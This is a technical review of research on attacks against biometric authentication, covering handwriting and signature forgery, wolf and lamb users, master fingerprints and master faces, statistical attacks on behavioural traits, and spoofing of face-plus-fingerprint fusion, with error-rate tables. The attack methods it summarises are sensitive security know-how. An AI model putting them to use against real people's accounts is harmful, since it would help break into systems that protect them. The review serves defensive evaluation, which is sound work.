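Recruiting and training forgers takes time, so Ballard and colleagues wrote a program to generate forgeries instead. It needs samples of the victim's other writing, recorded on a tablet, but no recording of the victim writing the passphrase. From these samples, the program picks letters and short letter groups that spell the passphrase, lines them up and joins them into one pen movement. It uses writing by other people with a similar style to fill in details the fragments lack, such as the usual gap and pause between two letters and the chance that a writer would connect them. It also imitates how cursive writers go back to dot an "i" or cross a "t".

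The forgery algorithm had only 15 samples from each victim, and it typically built a forgery from about seven of them, using fragments that averaged 1.64 characters. Even so, the equal error rate was 27.4% across the whole population of writers, without selecting the best forgeries.

The program produces a recording of pen movements, which an attacker would need a way to feed into the system. Ballard and colleagues were particularly concerned with systems that turn handwriting into an encryption key. Someone who steals a device protected by such a key may be able to test forgeries on another computer, without a tablet or a limit on attempts.

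In their companion study, the attacker had only writing on paper. Four people traced the shapes, and the program estimated the pen's speed from the habits of other writers. The EER was 17.2%, compared with 8.2% for untrained people who had watched a replay of the passphrase itself.

In an earlier paper, *The Effectiveness of Generative Attacks on an Online Handwriting Biometric*, Lopresti and Raim (2005) tested a 24-feature system on their own handwriting. At a false reject rate (FRR) of 5%, the false accept rate (FAR) was 0%, even when one of them wrote the other's passphrase. They then built forgeries from fragments and had a desktop computer try nearby feature values for up to a minute, checking each time for the right key. This adaptive attack succeeded 49% of the time, but the same search never made an ordinary impostor's attempt succeed.

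The test used only two writers, so its 0% is a poor estimate of the system's false acceptance rate (FAR). Lopresti and Raim argue that a system with low error rates may be less secure than one with higher rates, but they tested only one system, so they could not show this.

### Choosing features that are hard to copy

Earlier designers had favoured features that vary little when one person writes and a lot between people. That makes sense when the impostors are strangers writing normally. But a feature can be distinctive and still be easy to copy, so Ballard and colleagues scored each feature *f* by a different formula:

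*Q(f)* = (*a* − *r* + 1) / 2

Here *a* is the share of forgeries that miss the feature's allowed range, and *r* is the share of the owner's attempts that miss it. A feature scores 1 if forgers always miss its range and the owner never does, 0 if the opposite is true, and 0.5 if both miss it equally often. Ballard and colleagues measured *a* with the dynamic forgeries.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier checks two features, the slant of the writing and the rhythm of the pauses. The owner fails each check 5% of the time.

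| | Slant | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers writing normally who miss it | 80% | 60% |
| Forgers who miss it | 25% | 55% |
| Score if *a* comes from strangers | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Score if *a* comes from forgers (*Q*) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Slant is more distinctive than rhythm, but a forger can see it and copy it. At the same FRR, a system that checked only slant would accept 20% of strangers and 75% of forgeries, while one that checked only rhythm would accept 40% of strangers and 45% of forgeries. An engineer who could use only one feature would therefore choose slant after testing with strangers and rhythm after testing with forgers.

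Ballard and colleagues scored 144 features and took the best 40 spatial and best 40 temporal ones. They then removed any that owners missed more than 10% of the time or that other features made redundant, leaving the 36 used in the system. Total writing time scored highest, at 0.87, while the width of the writing scored 0.65. Since owners missed each retained feature at most 10% of the time, the formula implies that forgers missed the writing time in roughly 74–84% of attempts and the width in only 30–40%.

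The dynamic EER of 7.9% is probably too low because it was measured on the same dynamic forgeries used to select the features. The trained forgers produced new forgeries that were not used in the selection, which may explain some of the increase to 20.6%.

### Two sets of features compared

The companion study comes closest to comparing complete systems. It gives EERs for the older set of 24 features and the new set of 36.

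| Forgery | Older features | New features |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Dynamic | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| Trained | 23.2% | 20.1% |
| Generated from writing on paper | 18.6% | 17.2% |

The new features do better in every comparison, though their advantage is much smaller against trained forgers than against the dynamic forgers whose forgeries guided the feature selection. The results include no EER for naive forgeries, so they don't show whether the older features would have done better in an ordinary test.

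Ballard and colleagues found a large change in error rates and made a good case for choosing features differently, but they did not measure a reversal in the ranking of complete systems.

Their follow-up, *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security* (2007), again found that some people forge much better than others, that training makes good forgers more dangerous, and that some writers are easy to forge. It also found that most people are poor at judging whether handwriting is genuine, so having a clerk check the writing may not help much.

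The gap between results on ordinary tests and on forgeries persists with newer equipment. In *Under Pressure*, Van Kempen, Karl and colleagues (2024) asked 30 students to write and draw with an Apple Pencil, which records pressure and tilt as well as position. For each of the 21 words, phrases and drawings, average accuracy was at least 99% and the average EER was at most 0.52%. Yet forgers who could practise as long as they liked succeeded up to 21.3% of the time. The forgery test was small, with five forgers and six victims, and it too shows only a change in the level of error.

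### Signature benchmarks and a measured reversal

Ballard and colleagues caution that their findings about ordinary handwriting do not apply directly to signatures, which are more stylised. However, signature benchmarks often include a comparison missing from their work, scoring the same systems on both "random forgeries", which are other people's genuine signatures, and "skilled forgeries", which are deliberate copies.

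*SVC-onGoing* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of an open competition. In its office task, people signed with a stylus on a tablet. The skilled forgers had all seen an image of the signature, and some had also seen its movement. The table lists the ten systems in order of EER on random forgeries.

| System | Random forgeries | Skilled forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline DTW | 1.00% | 16.83% |
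| SIG | 1.08% | 10.16% |
| DLVC-Lab 2 | 1.66% | 4.75% |
| DLVC-Lab 1 | 1.75% | 4.66% |
| BiDA-Lab | 1.91% | 5.83% |
| TUSUR KIBEVS | 2.91% | 9.08% |
| MaD-Lab | 9.75% | 10.00% |
| SigStat 2 | 11.00% | 18.41% |
| SigStat 3 | 11.75% | 11.75% |
| SigStat 1 | 17.33% | 21.58% |

The baseline ranks first against random forgeries but eighth against skilled ones. It uses dynamic time warping (DTW), an older method that stretches or compresses two signatures in time until they line up, then adds up the remaining differences. DLVC-Lab 1, which uses a neural network to learn what DTW should compare, ranks fourth against random forgeries and first against skilled ones. Of the 45 pairs of systems, 14 change order between the two rankings.

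Some of those changes are too small to matter, such as the one between the two DLVC-Lab systems. The baseline's fall is harder to dismiss because it recurs in the mobile task, where different people signed with a finger on their own phones. There, the baseline ranks first of 14 systems on random forgeries, at 3.30%, and tenth on skilled ones, at 20.58%. In a third task, which combines comparisons from the other two, it falls from second place to last.

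The organisers used machine learning to select only high-quality forgeries for the competition, which makes the test more demanding. The selection may also have affected the systems' ranking. If it favoured forgeries that were close to the original by a measure similar to DTW, it would have put the baseline at a disadvantage. Tolosana and colleagues do not describe the method in enough detail to rule this out.

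A more recent comparison shows a smaller change in ranking. *GAFSV-Net* (Singhal and Sundaram, 2026) lists nine methods tested on signatures from 442 people. With four genuine signatures for reference, the two best and two worst methods rank the same on random and skilled forgeries, while the order in the middle changes. Unlike in the competition, DTW rises, from fifth on random forgeries to third on skilled ones, so its poor result there is not a fixed property of the method. The two comparisons differ in their rival methods, forgeries and implementation details.

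Two of the methods can be compared more directly because Singhal and Sundaram trained them with the same objective. On random forgeries, a small convolutional network had an EER of 1.63%, against 2.96% for MOMENT, a larger model already trained on many kinds of time series. On skilled forgeries, MOMENT had the lower EER, at 7.83% against 8.61%. The same reversal appeared when the systems had only one reference signature.

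Singhal and Sundaram also compared different inputs to one type of image network. One version received only the signature's shape, and another received patterns computed from the pen's speed, pressure and direction. The shape version was slightly better on random forgeries, with an EER of 2.01% against 2.37%. That gap is too small to rely on, since their full model's EER on random forgeries is 1.25% in one table and 1.02% in another. The shape version did much worse on skilled forgeries, with an EER of 15.68% against 9.04% for the movement version. Shape is enough to tell most people's signatures apart, but a forger can copy it from paper.

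## Choosing the victim or finding a sample that matches many people

Instead of practising an imitation of a chosen victim, as a handwriting forger does, an attacker can claim the identity of somebody they already resemble or present a sample that happens to match many people. Both attacks work because some pairs of impostor and victim match far more easily than others. The false accept rate (FAR) hides this variation because it is an average over many pairs.

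### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

In this invented example, the table gives the chance that a system accepts each of four impostors as each of four victims.

| Impostor | Victim 1 | Victim 2 | Victim 3 | Victim 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 16% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 6% |
| D | 12% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Average | 7% | 2% | 8% | 3% | 5% |

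The FAR is 5%. In the classification Doddington and colleagues devised for speaker recognition, impostor D is a wolf, who easily passes for others, and victim 3 is a lamb, who is easy to impersonate. The table doesn't show goats, who are hard to recognise, because they raise the false reject rate (FRR) rather than the FAR.

An attacker who knew these numbers could succeed more than 5% of the time. Recruiting D gives a 10% chance against a random victim, and a random impostor has an 8% chance against victim 3. The best option is for C to claim to be victim 1, which works 16% of the time. A tester who looked only at each person's average would miss this pair, because C is not the worst wolf and victim 1 is not the worst lamb.

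### What a FAR of 0.1% can hide

Suppose 1% of victims accept a given sample 10% of the time and the rest never accept it. The average acceptance rate is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. An attacker who makes five independent tries against one random victim has about a 0.4% chance of being accepted at least once. If the attacker can find a susceptible victim, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

This holds only if the tries are independent. A matcher normally returns the same result each time it receives the same image file, whereas a live voice or finger varies a little at each attempt.

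Some attackers don't care whose account they get into. If each of 1,000 accounts has a 0.1% chance of accepting the attacker, and the attacker makes one independent try against each, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A limit on tries per account would not stop this, because each account gets at most one failed attempt. The result hardly changes if the risk is uneven, with ten accounts accepting the attacker 10% of the time and the other 990 never doing so. The chance is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

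### Wolf attack probability

Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, give a formal measure of the danger from wolves. For an input *w*, let *A(w)* be the probability that the system accepts *w* as a user, averaged over all users. The wolf attack probability is

WAP = the largest value of *A(w)* over all possible inputs *w*.

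A wolf is any input, including an artificial one, that the system accepts more often than it accepts an average person under a random identity. A universal wolf is one that the system always accepts. The definition assumes that the attacker knows the system's algorithms completely but has no sample from the victim. WAP is therefore the best success rate, *S\**, for an attacker who gets one try and knows nothing about the victim. In the table above, WAP is at least 10%, and an artificial input might succeed more often.

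Inuma and colleagues blame the usual practice of applying one threshold to every input. Suppose a matcher accepts an input when its distance to a template is below 0.407. For one input, the distances to different people's templates have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If distances are normally distributed, this input matches 0.1% of templates, while a second input with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.06 matches about 6%.

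Inuma and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each input, set at *m* + *ασ*, where *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that input's distances and *α* is the same for every input. With *α* = −3.09, the second input's threshold falls to about 0.315 and it too matches only 0.1% of templates. They prove that every input then has the same acceptance rate, so no input is a wolf. The proof assumes that the designer knows *m* and *σ* exactly for every possible input. In practice the designer can only estimate them, and an attacker could look for inputs where the estimates are wrong. The rule also limits only each input's average acceptance rate across templates, so it doesn't stop an attacker from choosing a particular victim.

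### One lamb among 249 irises

In *Targeted Impersonation As A Tool For The Detection Of Biometric System Vulnerabilities*, Bustard, Carter and Nixon repeated their earlier face experiment using irises, with an open-source matcher and good-quality pictures of 249 people. Each person took a turn as the attacker, who was given half of every person's pictures. The attacker claimed the identity of whoever scored as most similar in those pictures, and was then tested against the victim's remaining pictures. This attack is adaptive because the attacker needs a copy of the matcher to choose a victim.

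The equal error rate (EER) in the ordinary test was 11%. At the same threshold, the system accepted 75% of targeted attempts. Every attacker chose the same victim, a person whose iris the software rated as unusually obscured, for example by an eyelid.

The matcher turns each iris into a string of bits and measures the share of visible bits that disagree. Two different people's irises disagree on about half. When few bits are visible, that share varies more from one comparison to the next, so a stranger is more likely to fall below the threshold by luck. John Daugman, who developed the recognition method that the matcher uses, had already proposed a correction:

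corrected distance = 0.5 − (0.5 − raw distance) × √(*n*/911)

Here *n* is the number of bits compared, and 911 is roughly the number in a typical comparison. A raw distance of 0.35 stays the same when 911 bits are compared but rises to about 0.425 when only 228 are. Inuma and colleagues regard Daugman's rule as a partial version of their own, because it adjusts for the number of bits but treats every bit as equally informative.

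The correction barely changed the EER, but it cut the acceptance rate for targeted attempts from 75% to 31%. As with faces, two versions that nearly tied in the ordinary test differed widely under attack, though this does not amount to a rank reversal.

Bustard and colleagues also varied the number of potential victims. With the correction, the percentage of targeted attempts accepted followed 3.8 ln(*x*) + 10.5, where *x* is the number of people the attacker can choose from. Each doubling of *x* adds about 2.6 percentage points. They extrapolate to 70% acceptance at 5.7 million potential victims, far beyond the 249 in their test. Without the correction, the curve didn't fit well because acceptance jumped whenever the potential victims included the one lamb.

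The correction's advantage also depends on how well the attacker can judge similarity. Adding noise to the scores used for choosing victims quickly reduced attackers' success against the uncorrected system, because they no longer found the lamb. Their success against the corrected system started lower but fell much more slowly.

### Fingerprints that match many people

Phone fingerprint sensors are often too small to capture a whole finger, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a new print if it matches any of them. A partial print has less detail than a full one, and each stored print gives a stranger another chance to match.

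Roy and colleagues called partial fingerprints that match an unusually large number of people MasterPrints. According to *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019), they set the threshold at matching 4% of other subjects, and 1,203 of the 8,220 partial prints in a dataset from an optical sensor qualified. The five best prints together matched 65% of the people in that dataset and 26% of those in a dataset from a capacitive sensor, the type common in phones.

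In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) generated complete fingerprint images instead of selecting existing prints. They trained a neural network to turn lists of 100 numbers into realistic fingerprints, then used a search program to adjust the numbers so that the resulting print would match as many people as possible. The search used a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, and half of a dataset with 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. They tested the results on the other half, which came from 360 different people.

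| False match rate per partial print | Ordinary print, one try | DeepMasterPrint, one try | Roy and colleagues' five templates, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | at most 0.12% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | at most 1.2% | 22.5% | 30.7% |
| 1% | at most 12% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The last two columns give the share of people matched. The second column is a calculated upper limit. With 12 stored prints, a stranger's chance of a match is at most 12 times the false match rate for a single print. At the middle setting, the artificial print therefore did about 19 times as well as an ordinary one. Comparing 22.5% with 0.1% would exaggerate the effect, because 22.5% is per person and 0.1% is per stored print. At the strictest setting, 1.1% is only four people.

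The network's images matched other people twice as often as real prints did, even before any search. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the network reproduces common features more often than they occur in real fingerprints.

They then tried two prints on matchers that the search had not used, so this attack was fixed. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a print modelled on inked fingerprints matched 23% of people on the Bozorth3 matcher but only 0.8% on Innovatrics. A print modelled on capacitive images matched 2.8% on Bozorth3 and 3.6% on Innovatrics. So two matchers with the same false match rate can differ greatly under attack, but a single master print can't show which is safer. Bontrager and colleagues give no FRRs and set every matcher to the same false match rates, so their experiment measures how much the risk rises but can't show whether the matchers' ranking changes.

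All of these attacks used digital images. An attacker trying to unlock a phone would also have to turn the image into a physical fake that the sensor accepts.

*PrintListener* (2024) describes a more recent attack that uses the sound of finger friction. At a FAR of 0.1%, the attack matched 49% to 54% of users within five tries, depending on their fingerprint pattern. Partial prints were again much more vulnerable than complete ones.

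### Master faces

Earlier researchers had also produced "master faces", artificial faces meant to match many people. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) found that these worked poorly on people and face recognition models that the attacker had not used to create the faces. Its theoretical explanation was that a model that separates identities perfectly can tell apart far more people than any one face could match.

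Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that the attack can work against recent models when the attacker can query the same face-matching service that the target system uses. They tested open-source models and Amazon's commercial service, and compared sets of 5, 10 or 30 master faces with the same number of ordinary faces.

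| System at a false match rate of 0.01% | Tries | Ordinary faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source model | 5 | 0.05% | 0.44% |
| Open-source model | 30 | 0.33% | 1.69% |
| Amazon's service | 5 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Amazon's service | 30 | 0.29% | 0.82% |

The figures are the shares of people in the first of two test datasets whom at least one master face matched. The largest increase was 9.5-fold, at a false match rate of 0.001%, but master faces matched only 0.076% of people at that setting. The absolute risk to any one person is therefore still small, far below the figures for partial fingerprints. Paik and colleagues set every system to the same false match rates, so this is again evidence only about the level of risk. They used digital images and did not attack any deployed system.

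### Behaviour that many people share

An attacker can do something similar with behaviour, such as the way people type or walk. Habib, Khan and colleagues (2023) tested five traits with four types of classifier in *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*. They split the people in each dataset into two halves, prepared the attack with one half and used the other as victims, then swapped the halves.

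Earlier attacks of this kind often began with the population's average behaviour. That works badly when people fall into several groups, because the average may not resemble anyone. Habib and colleagues instead grouped similar samples, estimated the region that each person's behaviour occupied within each group, and found where these regions overlapped. Their attack first tries the centre of the overlap shared by the most people, then moves to other overlaps. They call it a hypervolume attack, since a hypervolume is a region in a space with many dimensions. Unlike the random feature vectors described earlier, the inputs it tries resemble real behaviour.

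The attack broke into an average of 37% of accounts on the first try across the five traits and four classifiers, compared with 19% for the next best method. By the fifth try, the figures were 67% and 49%. For one classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), the attack's success closely followed the classifier's ordinary error.

| Trait | EER | Accounts broken on first try | Accounts broken by fifth try |
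|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| Keystrokes | 7% | 14% | 52% |
| Walking | 11% | 31% | 61% |
| Touch | 23% | 43% | 92% |
| Mouse movement | 29% | 92% | 100% |

The EER badly understates the risk here, but ranking the five traits by EER gives the right order, although the order of voice and keystrokes depends on the number of tries. After ten tries, the attack had broken 52% of voice accounts and 57% of keystroke accounts. Averaged over the whole series of attempts, the share of accounts already broken was 69% for voice and 66% for keystrokes, so voice must have become the weaker of the two later.

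On mouse movements, a random forest had a lower EER than a neural network (24% against 32%) but did worse under the hypervolume attack, which had broken an average of 97% of accounts for the random forest and 85% for the network. Habib and colleagues do not report setting the classifiers to a common FRR, so the network may have done better partly because it rejected more attempts of every kind. For the other four traits, the random forest did best under attack and had the lowest EER or came within about a percentage point of it.

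The attack a tester chooses matters at least as much. MasterKey, an older method that starts from the population average and moves outwards in steps, broke into almost no accounts when used against random forests trained on voices, while the hypervolume attack broke into 68% on average. A tester who had tried only MasterKey would have judged the voice system almost immune to attack.

Habib and colleagues also propose a way to detect such attacks. Genuine users who are rejected usually submit another sample close to the first, while an efficient attacker submits one from a different region. Their detector caught 94% of the attacks it was tested on and wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine users' samples. It needs at least two samples, so it can't stop an attack that succeeds on the first try. An attacker could also evade it by taking smaller steps, but would then need more attempts.

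### Guesses and database size

In identification, nobody claims an identity. The system compares one sample with every enrolled template, so each guess is an attack on all the users at once. If the false match rate is *f* and there are *N* users whose matches are independent, a guess succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. While *Nf* is small, the median number of guesses before a success is about

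ln 2 / (*Nf*).

In verification, the attacker has to claim each identity in turn, so the number of attempts is *N* times as large.

*Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* combines this calculation with the "biometric birthday problem", which is to find the probability that at least two enrolled users match each other. *N* users form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the probability is 1 − (1 − *f*)^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2). For a false match rate of one in a million, the formulas give these results.

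| Enrolled users | Median guesses for an outsider | Chance that some two users match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69,000 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 690 | 39% |
| 1,180 | 590 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 7 | almost 100% |

According to the paper's text, such a system can hold about 100 users before the chance of a matching pair reaches 50%, but the paper's formula gives about 1,180.

*Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi, 2023) allows each user to have a different false match rate. The median number of guesses needed to match any user is then roughly ln 2 divided by the sum of those rates. Lambs, the users who are easiest to impersonate, therefore make no difference to an attacker who guesses at random and would accept any account, as long as the average rate stays the same.

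Independence is a stronger assumption. It means that a sample that matches one user is no more likely to match another, and wolves violate it. Without independence, *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* shows only that each guess succeeds with a probability between *f* and *Nf*. For 1,000 users and a false match rate of one in a million, the median number of guesses needed could be anywhere from about 690 to about 690,000.

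The upper figure is reassuring only if the attacker guesses at random. Suppose one sample in a million matched every user and the rest matched nobody. A random guess would then succeed one time in a million, however many people were enrolled, but an attacker who had found that sample would get in on the first try. The analysis covers only attackers who don't learn from earlier guesses, so it doesn't cover a search for such samples.

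Paik and colleagues replace the false match rate with *ρ*, the share of people matched by at least one face in a set of master faces. The chance of getting into a system with *N* enrolled people is then 1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᴺ. With 30 tries against Amazon's service at a false match rate of 0.01%, *ρ* was 0.82% for master faces and 0.29% for ordinary ones. In a building with 100 enrolled people, the chances of getting in would be about 56% and 26%. This calculation assumes that the enrolled people are independent of one another. If many of them look alike, a set of faces that misses one is more likely to miss the others, and the true chance would be lower.

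## Combining face and fingerprint when one of them is faked

Attackers can use master prints or well-chosen victims to fool a matcher that checks a single trait. Researchers long believed that a system that checks two traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, would also stop attackers who use fakes, because they would have to fake both. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, points out that this belief rested on intuition and on the low error rates of combined systems in ordinary tests. In Akhtar's tests, one combined system accepted 1% of ordinary impostors but 65% of impostors who showed their own face and a latex copy of the victim's fingerprint.

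### Three ways to combine scores

A fusion rule turns the two matchers' scores into one number, which the system compares with a threshold. Let *s*₁ be the face score and *s*₂ the fingerprint score. The sum rule uses *s*₁ + *s*₂ and the product rule uses *s*₁ × *s*₂. The likelihood ratio rule (LLR) uses training data to estimate how common each score is among genuine users (*G*) and among impostors (*I*):

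LLR = *p*(*s*₁|*G*) *p*(*s*₂|*G*) / [ *p*(*s*₁|*I*) *p*(*s*₂|*I*) ].

Here *p*(*s*₁|*G*) is the probability density of the face score *s*₁ among genuine users, and the other terms are defined the same way. Multiplying the terms assumes the two scores are independent within each group.

Fusion lowers ordinary error because a stranger whose face resembles the victim's rarely has a similar fingerprint too. If the two scores are independent and have equal variance, averaging them keeps the gap between the genuine and impostor means but cuts the standard deviation by about 29%, so the two groups overlap less. In *Multimodal Biometric Fusion*, Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2013) measured equal error rates of 6.55% for a face matcher and 4.11% for an iris matcher, but 0.83% for the sum of their scores.

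In this invented example, the sum threshold is 1.0 and the product threshold is 0.3.

| Person | Face | Fingerprint | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary impostor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Impostor with one good fake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Genuine user with a cut finger | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.24 |

Both rules handle the first two people correctly. The impostor with a fake just reaches the sum threshold and gets in, but falls well short of the product threshold. But the product rule also rejects the user with the cut finger, and a sum threshold of 1.2 would have rejected both that user and the impostor with the fake. Comparing any two systems fairly requires equal false reject rates (FRRs).

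If the score distributions are known exactly, the likelihood ratio gives the lowest possible FRR at any chosen false accept rate (FAR), as *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* (Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, 2011) notes. But designers estimate *p*(*s*|*I*) from impostors who present their own traits, so the guarantee doesn't cover impostors who present a fake one.

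Suppose a fingerprint score of 0.8 is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among strangers, while a face score of 0.2 is 20 times as common among strangers as among genuine users. The combined ratio is 10,000/20 = 500, which would pass a threshold of 100. That is sensible if the only impostors are strangers using their own fingers, since a high fingerprint score and a low face score usually come from a genuine user in bad light. But the figure of 10,000 is wrong for an attacker with a fake fingerprint, because it was calculated from strangers using their own fingers.

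### A second trait can open a new way in

Adding a face check to a fingerprint check can let in an attacker whom the fingerprint check alone would have stopped. For example, a door might have only a fingerprint reader, set to accept scores of 0.5 or more. An attacker has a photograph of the owner but no copy of the owner's fingerprint. The attacker's own finger scores 0.2, so the door stays shut. The owner then adds a camera and combines the two scores with the sum rule, at a threshold of 1.0. The photograph scores 0.8 and the attacker's finger still scores 0.2, so the total reaches 1.0 and the door opens.

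Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, argue in general terms that a combined system has more points to attack, and that an attacker may need to defeat only some of them. They found that a face and fingerprint system accepted far more impostors when either trait was faked. Akhtar's tests include the case of the door, and at a FAR of 1% the sum rule accepted 15.6% of impostors who used their own finger and showed the camera a photograph on a laptop screen.

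An extra trait can also help the defender. Akhtar found that attackers who faked both traits of a combined system succeeded less often than attackers who faked the one trait of a single-trait system. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), a simulation study, also found that combined systems were generally more robust than single matchers, though not always. The effect depends largely on which trait the attacker can fake. Adding a face camera to a fingerprint lock helps an attacker who has only a photograph, but it may make the lock harder to open for one who has only a fake fingerprint.

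### Early tests assumed perfect fakes

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) first challenged the belief in combined systems in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, without using any fakes. They assumed that a successful fake gets the same scores as the real trait, so *p*(*s*|*F*) = *p*(*s*|*G*), where *F* stands for a fake. Under this assumption, a tester can simulate a fake face by pairing one of the victim's real face images with a stranger's fingerprint.

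They proposed two new fusion rules and found both more robust than traditional ones. One uses fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "fairly high". The other, the extended LLR, expands the likelihood ratio's description of impostors to include some who use fakes. A high score on one trait then counts for less when the score on the other is low.

Two of the three researchers and another colleague reported figures in a conference paper, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009). They created "virtual users" by pairing faces from one database with fingerprints from another. For the extended LLR, they assumed that 1% of impostor attempts involve fakes, and they used their judgement to choose settings that reflect how hard each trait is to fake. They set every rule to a FAR of 0.1% and then simulated perfect fake faces.

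| Fusion rule | Impostors with a perfect fake face accepted |
|---|---|
| LLR | 42.99% |
| Fuzzy logic | 4.71% |
| Extended LLR | 4.33% |

The LLR had performed best in the ordinary tests, so the ranking reversed under attack, though only for simulated attacks. The comparison holds FAR equal but not FRR, so part of the gap may arise because the other rules also reject more genuine users. The extended LLR was also tested on exactly the kind of fake that its designers had assumed.

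### Tests with real fakes

Researchers at the University of Cagliari then tested combined systems with actual fake faces and fingerprints. The fake fingerprints in Akhtar's thesis were copies made of silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate with the owners' cooperation. The fake faces were photographs, printed or shown on a laptop screen. Because no public collection had fakes of both traits from the same people, Akhtar also used virtual users and averaged the results over 25 random pairings and splits of the data.

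The table gives the results for latex fingerprints and laptop photographs, with every rule at a FAR of 1%. The weighted sum gives more weight to the trait that better separates genuine users from impostors.

| Fusion rule | Genuine users rejected | Fake face accepted | Fake fingerprint accepted | Both fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Product | 5.2% | 1.9% | 63.2% | 66.6% |
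| Weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| LLR | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Extended LLR | 5.6% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 66.0% |

A fake fingerprint worked almost as well alone as with a fake face under every rule except the plain sum. The fingerprint matcher was much better than the face matcher at telling people apart, so the fingerprint score largely determined the result. Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on the scores of 517 people. When they moved the impostors' fingerprint scores only 15% of the way towards genuine scores, the LLR's acceptance rate rose from 1% to more than 50%.

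A fake therefore helps an attacker most against the more accurate matcher. The face matcher in Akhtar's tests compared landmarks such as the eyes and nose, an approach that predates current face recognition. In a system with a modern face matcher and a weaker fingerprint matcher, a fake face would presumably help the attacker more than a fake fingerprint.

The plain sum rejects the most genuine users but accepts by far the fewest fake fingerprints, an apparent rank reversal. Much of its advantage on fakes comes from comparing the rules at the same FAR. The sum's lead on latex fingerprints is much smaller in a fairer comparison using Akhtar's results at other thresholds, where the sum rejects 10.0% of genuine users and accepts 44% of latex fingerprints, while the product rejects 8.6% and accepts 53%.

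With silicone fingerprints, the advantage disappears. At a FAR of 1%, the sum accepts only 2.3% of the fakes and the product accepts 19.5%, but the sum also rejects 28.8% of genuine users, compared with 2.5% for the product. With a stricter threshold, the product rejects 4.7% of genuine users and accepts 9.3% of the fakes. Both rates are lower than those of the sum with a looser threshold, which rejects 15.1% of genuine users and accepts 18.6% of the fakes.

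The other four rules differ by less than two percentage points in every column of the latex table, and these differences are mostly within the variation between runs. In the tables, the extended LLR performs about as well as the ordinary LLR, although Akhtar describes it as significantly worse than the standard rules. These tests provide strong evidence that fakes raise the error level, but little evidence that fakes change the ranking of the rules.

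### The order depends on which trait is faked

In a later chapter, Akhtar ranked eight rules against silicone fingerprints and laptop photographs. The three additional rules were:

- the weighted product, *s*₁ʷ × *s*₂¹⁻ʷ, where the weight *w* is chosen from the data;
- the perceptron, which is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1;
- the Bayesian rule, *s*₁*s*₂ / [ (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *s*₁*s*₂ ].

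All eight were set to a FAR of 1%.

| Fusion rule | Fake faces accepted | Fake fingerprints accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Extended LLR | 2.26% | 60.31% |
| LLR | 2.29% | 60.32% |
| Weighted product | 10.72% | 51.10% |
| Weighted sum | 18.37% | 42.59% |
| Perceptron | 20.95% | 44.11% |
| Bayesian | 23.47% | 1.05% |
| Sum | 23.49% | 1.15% |
| Product | 23.57% | 1.33% |

Of the 28 pairs of rules, 23 change order between the two columns. The two likelihood ratio rules are the best against fake faces and the worst against fake fingerprints. The orders stay the same when the thresholds are strict enough to reject every ordinary impostor in the data, except that the Bayesian, sum and product rules then tie at 0% for fake fingerprints. At that setting, the LLR accepts 0.05% of fake faces and 50.43% of fake fingerprints.

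These reversals are between one attack and another, not between ordinary error and attack error. Akhtar's ranking doesn't include FRRs, so the Bayesian, sum and product rules may accept few fake fingerprints because they reject many genuine users. The product rule's place in the ranking is also unstable, since it accepted 19.5% of the fake fingerprints at the same FAR in the earlier silicone test, which used different face data.

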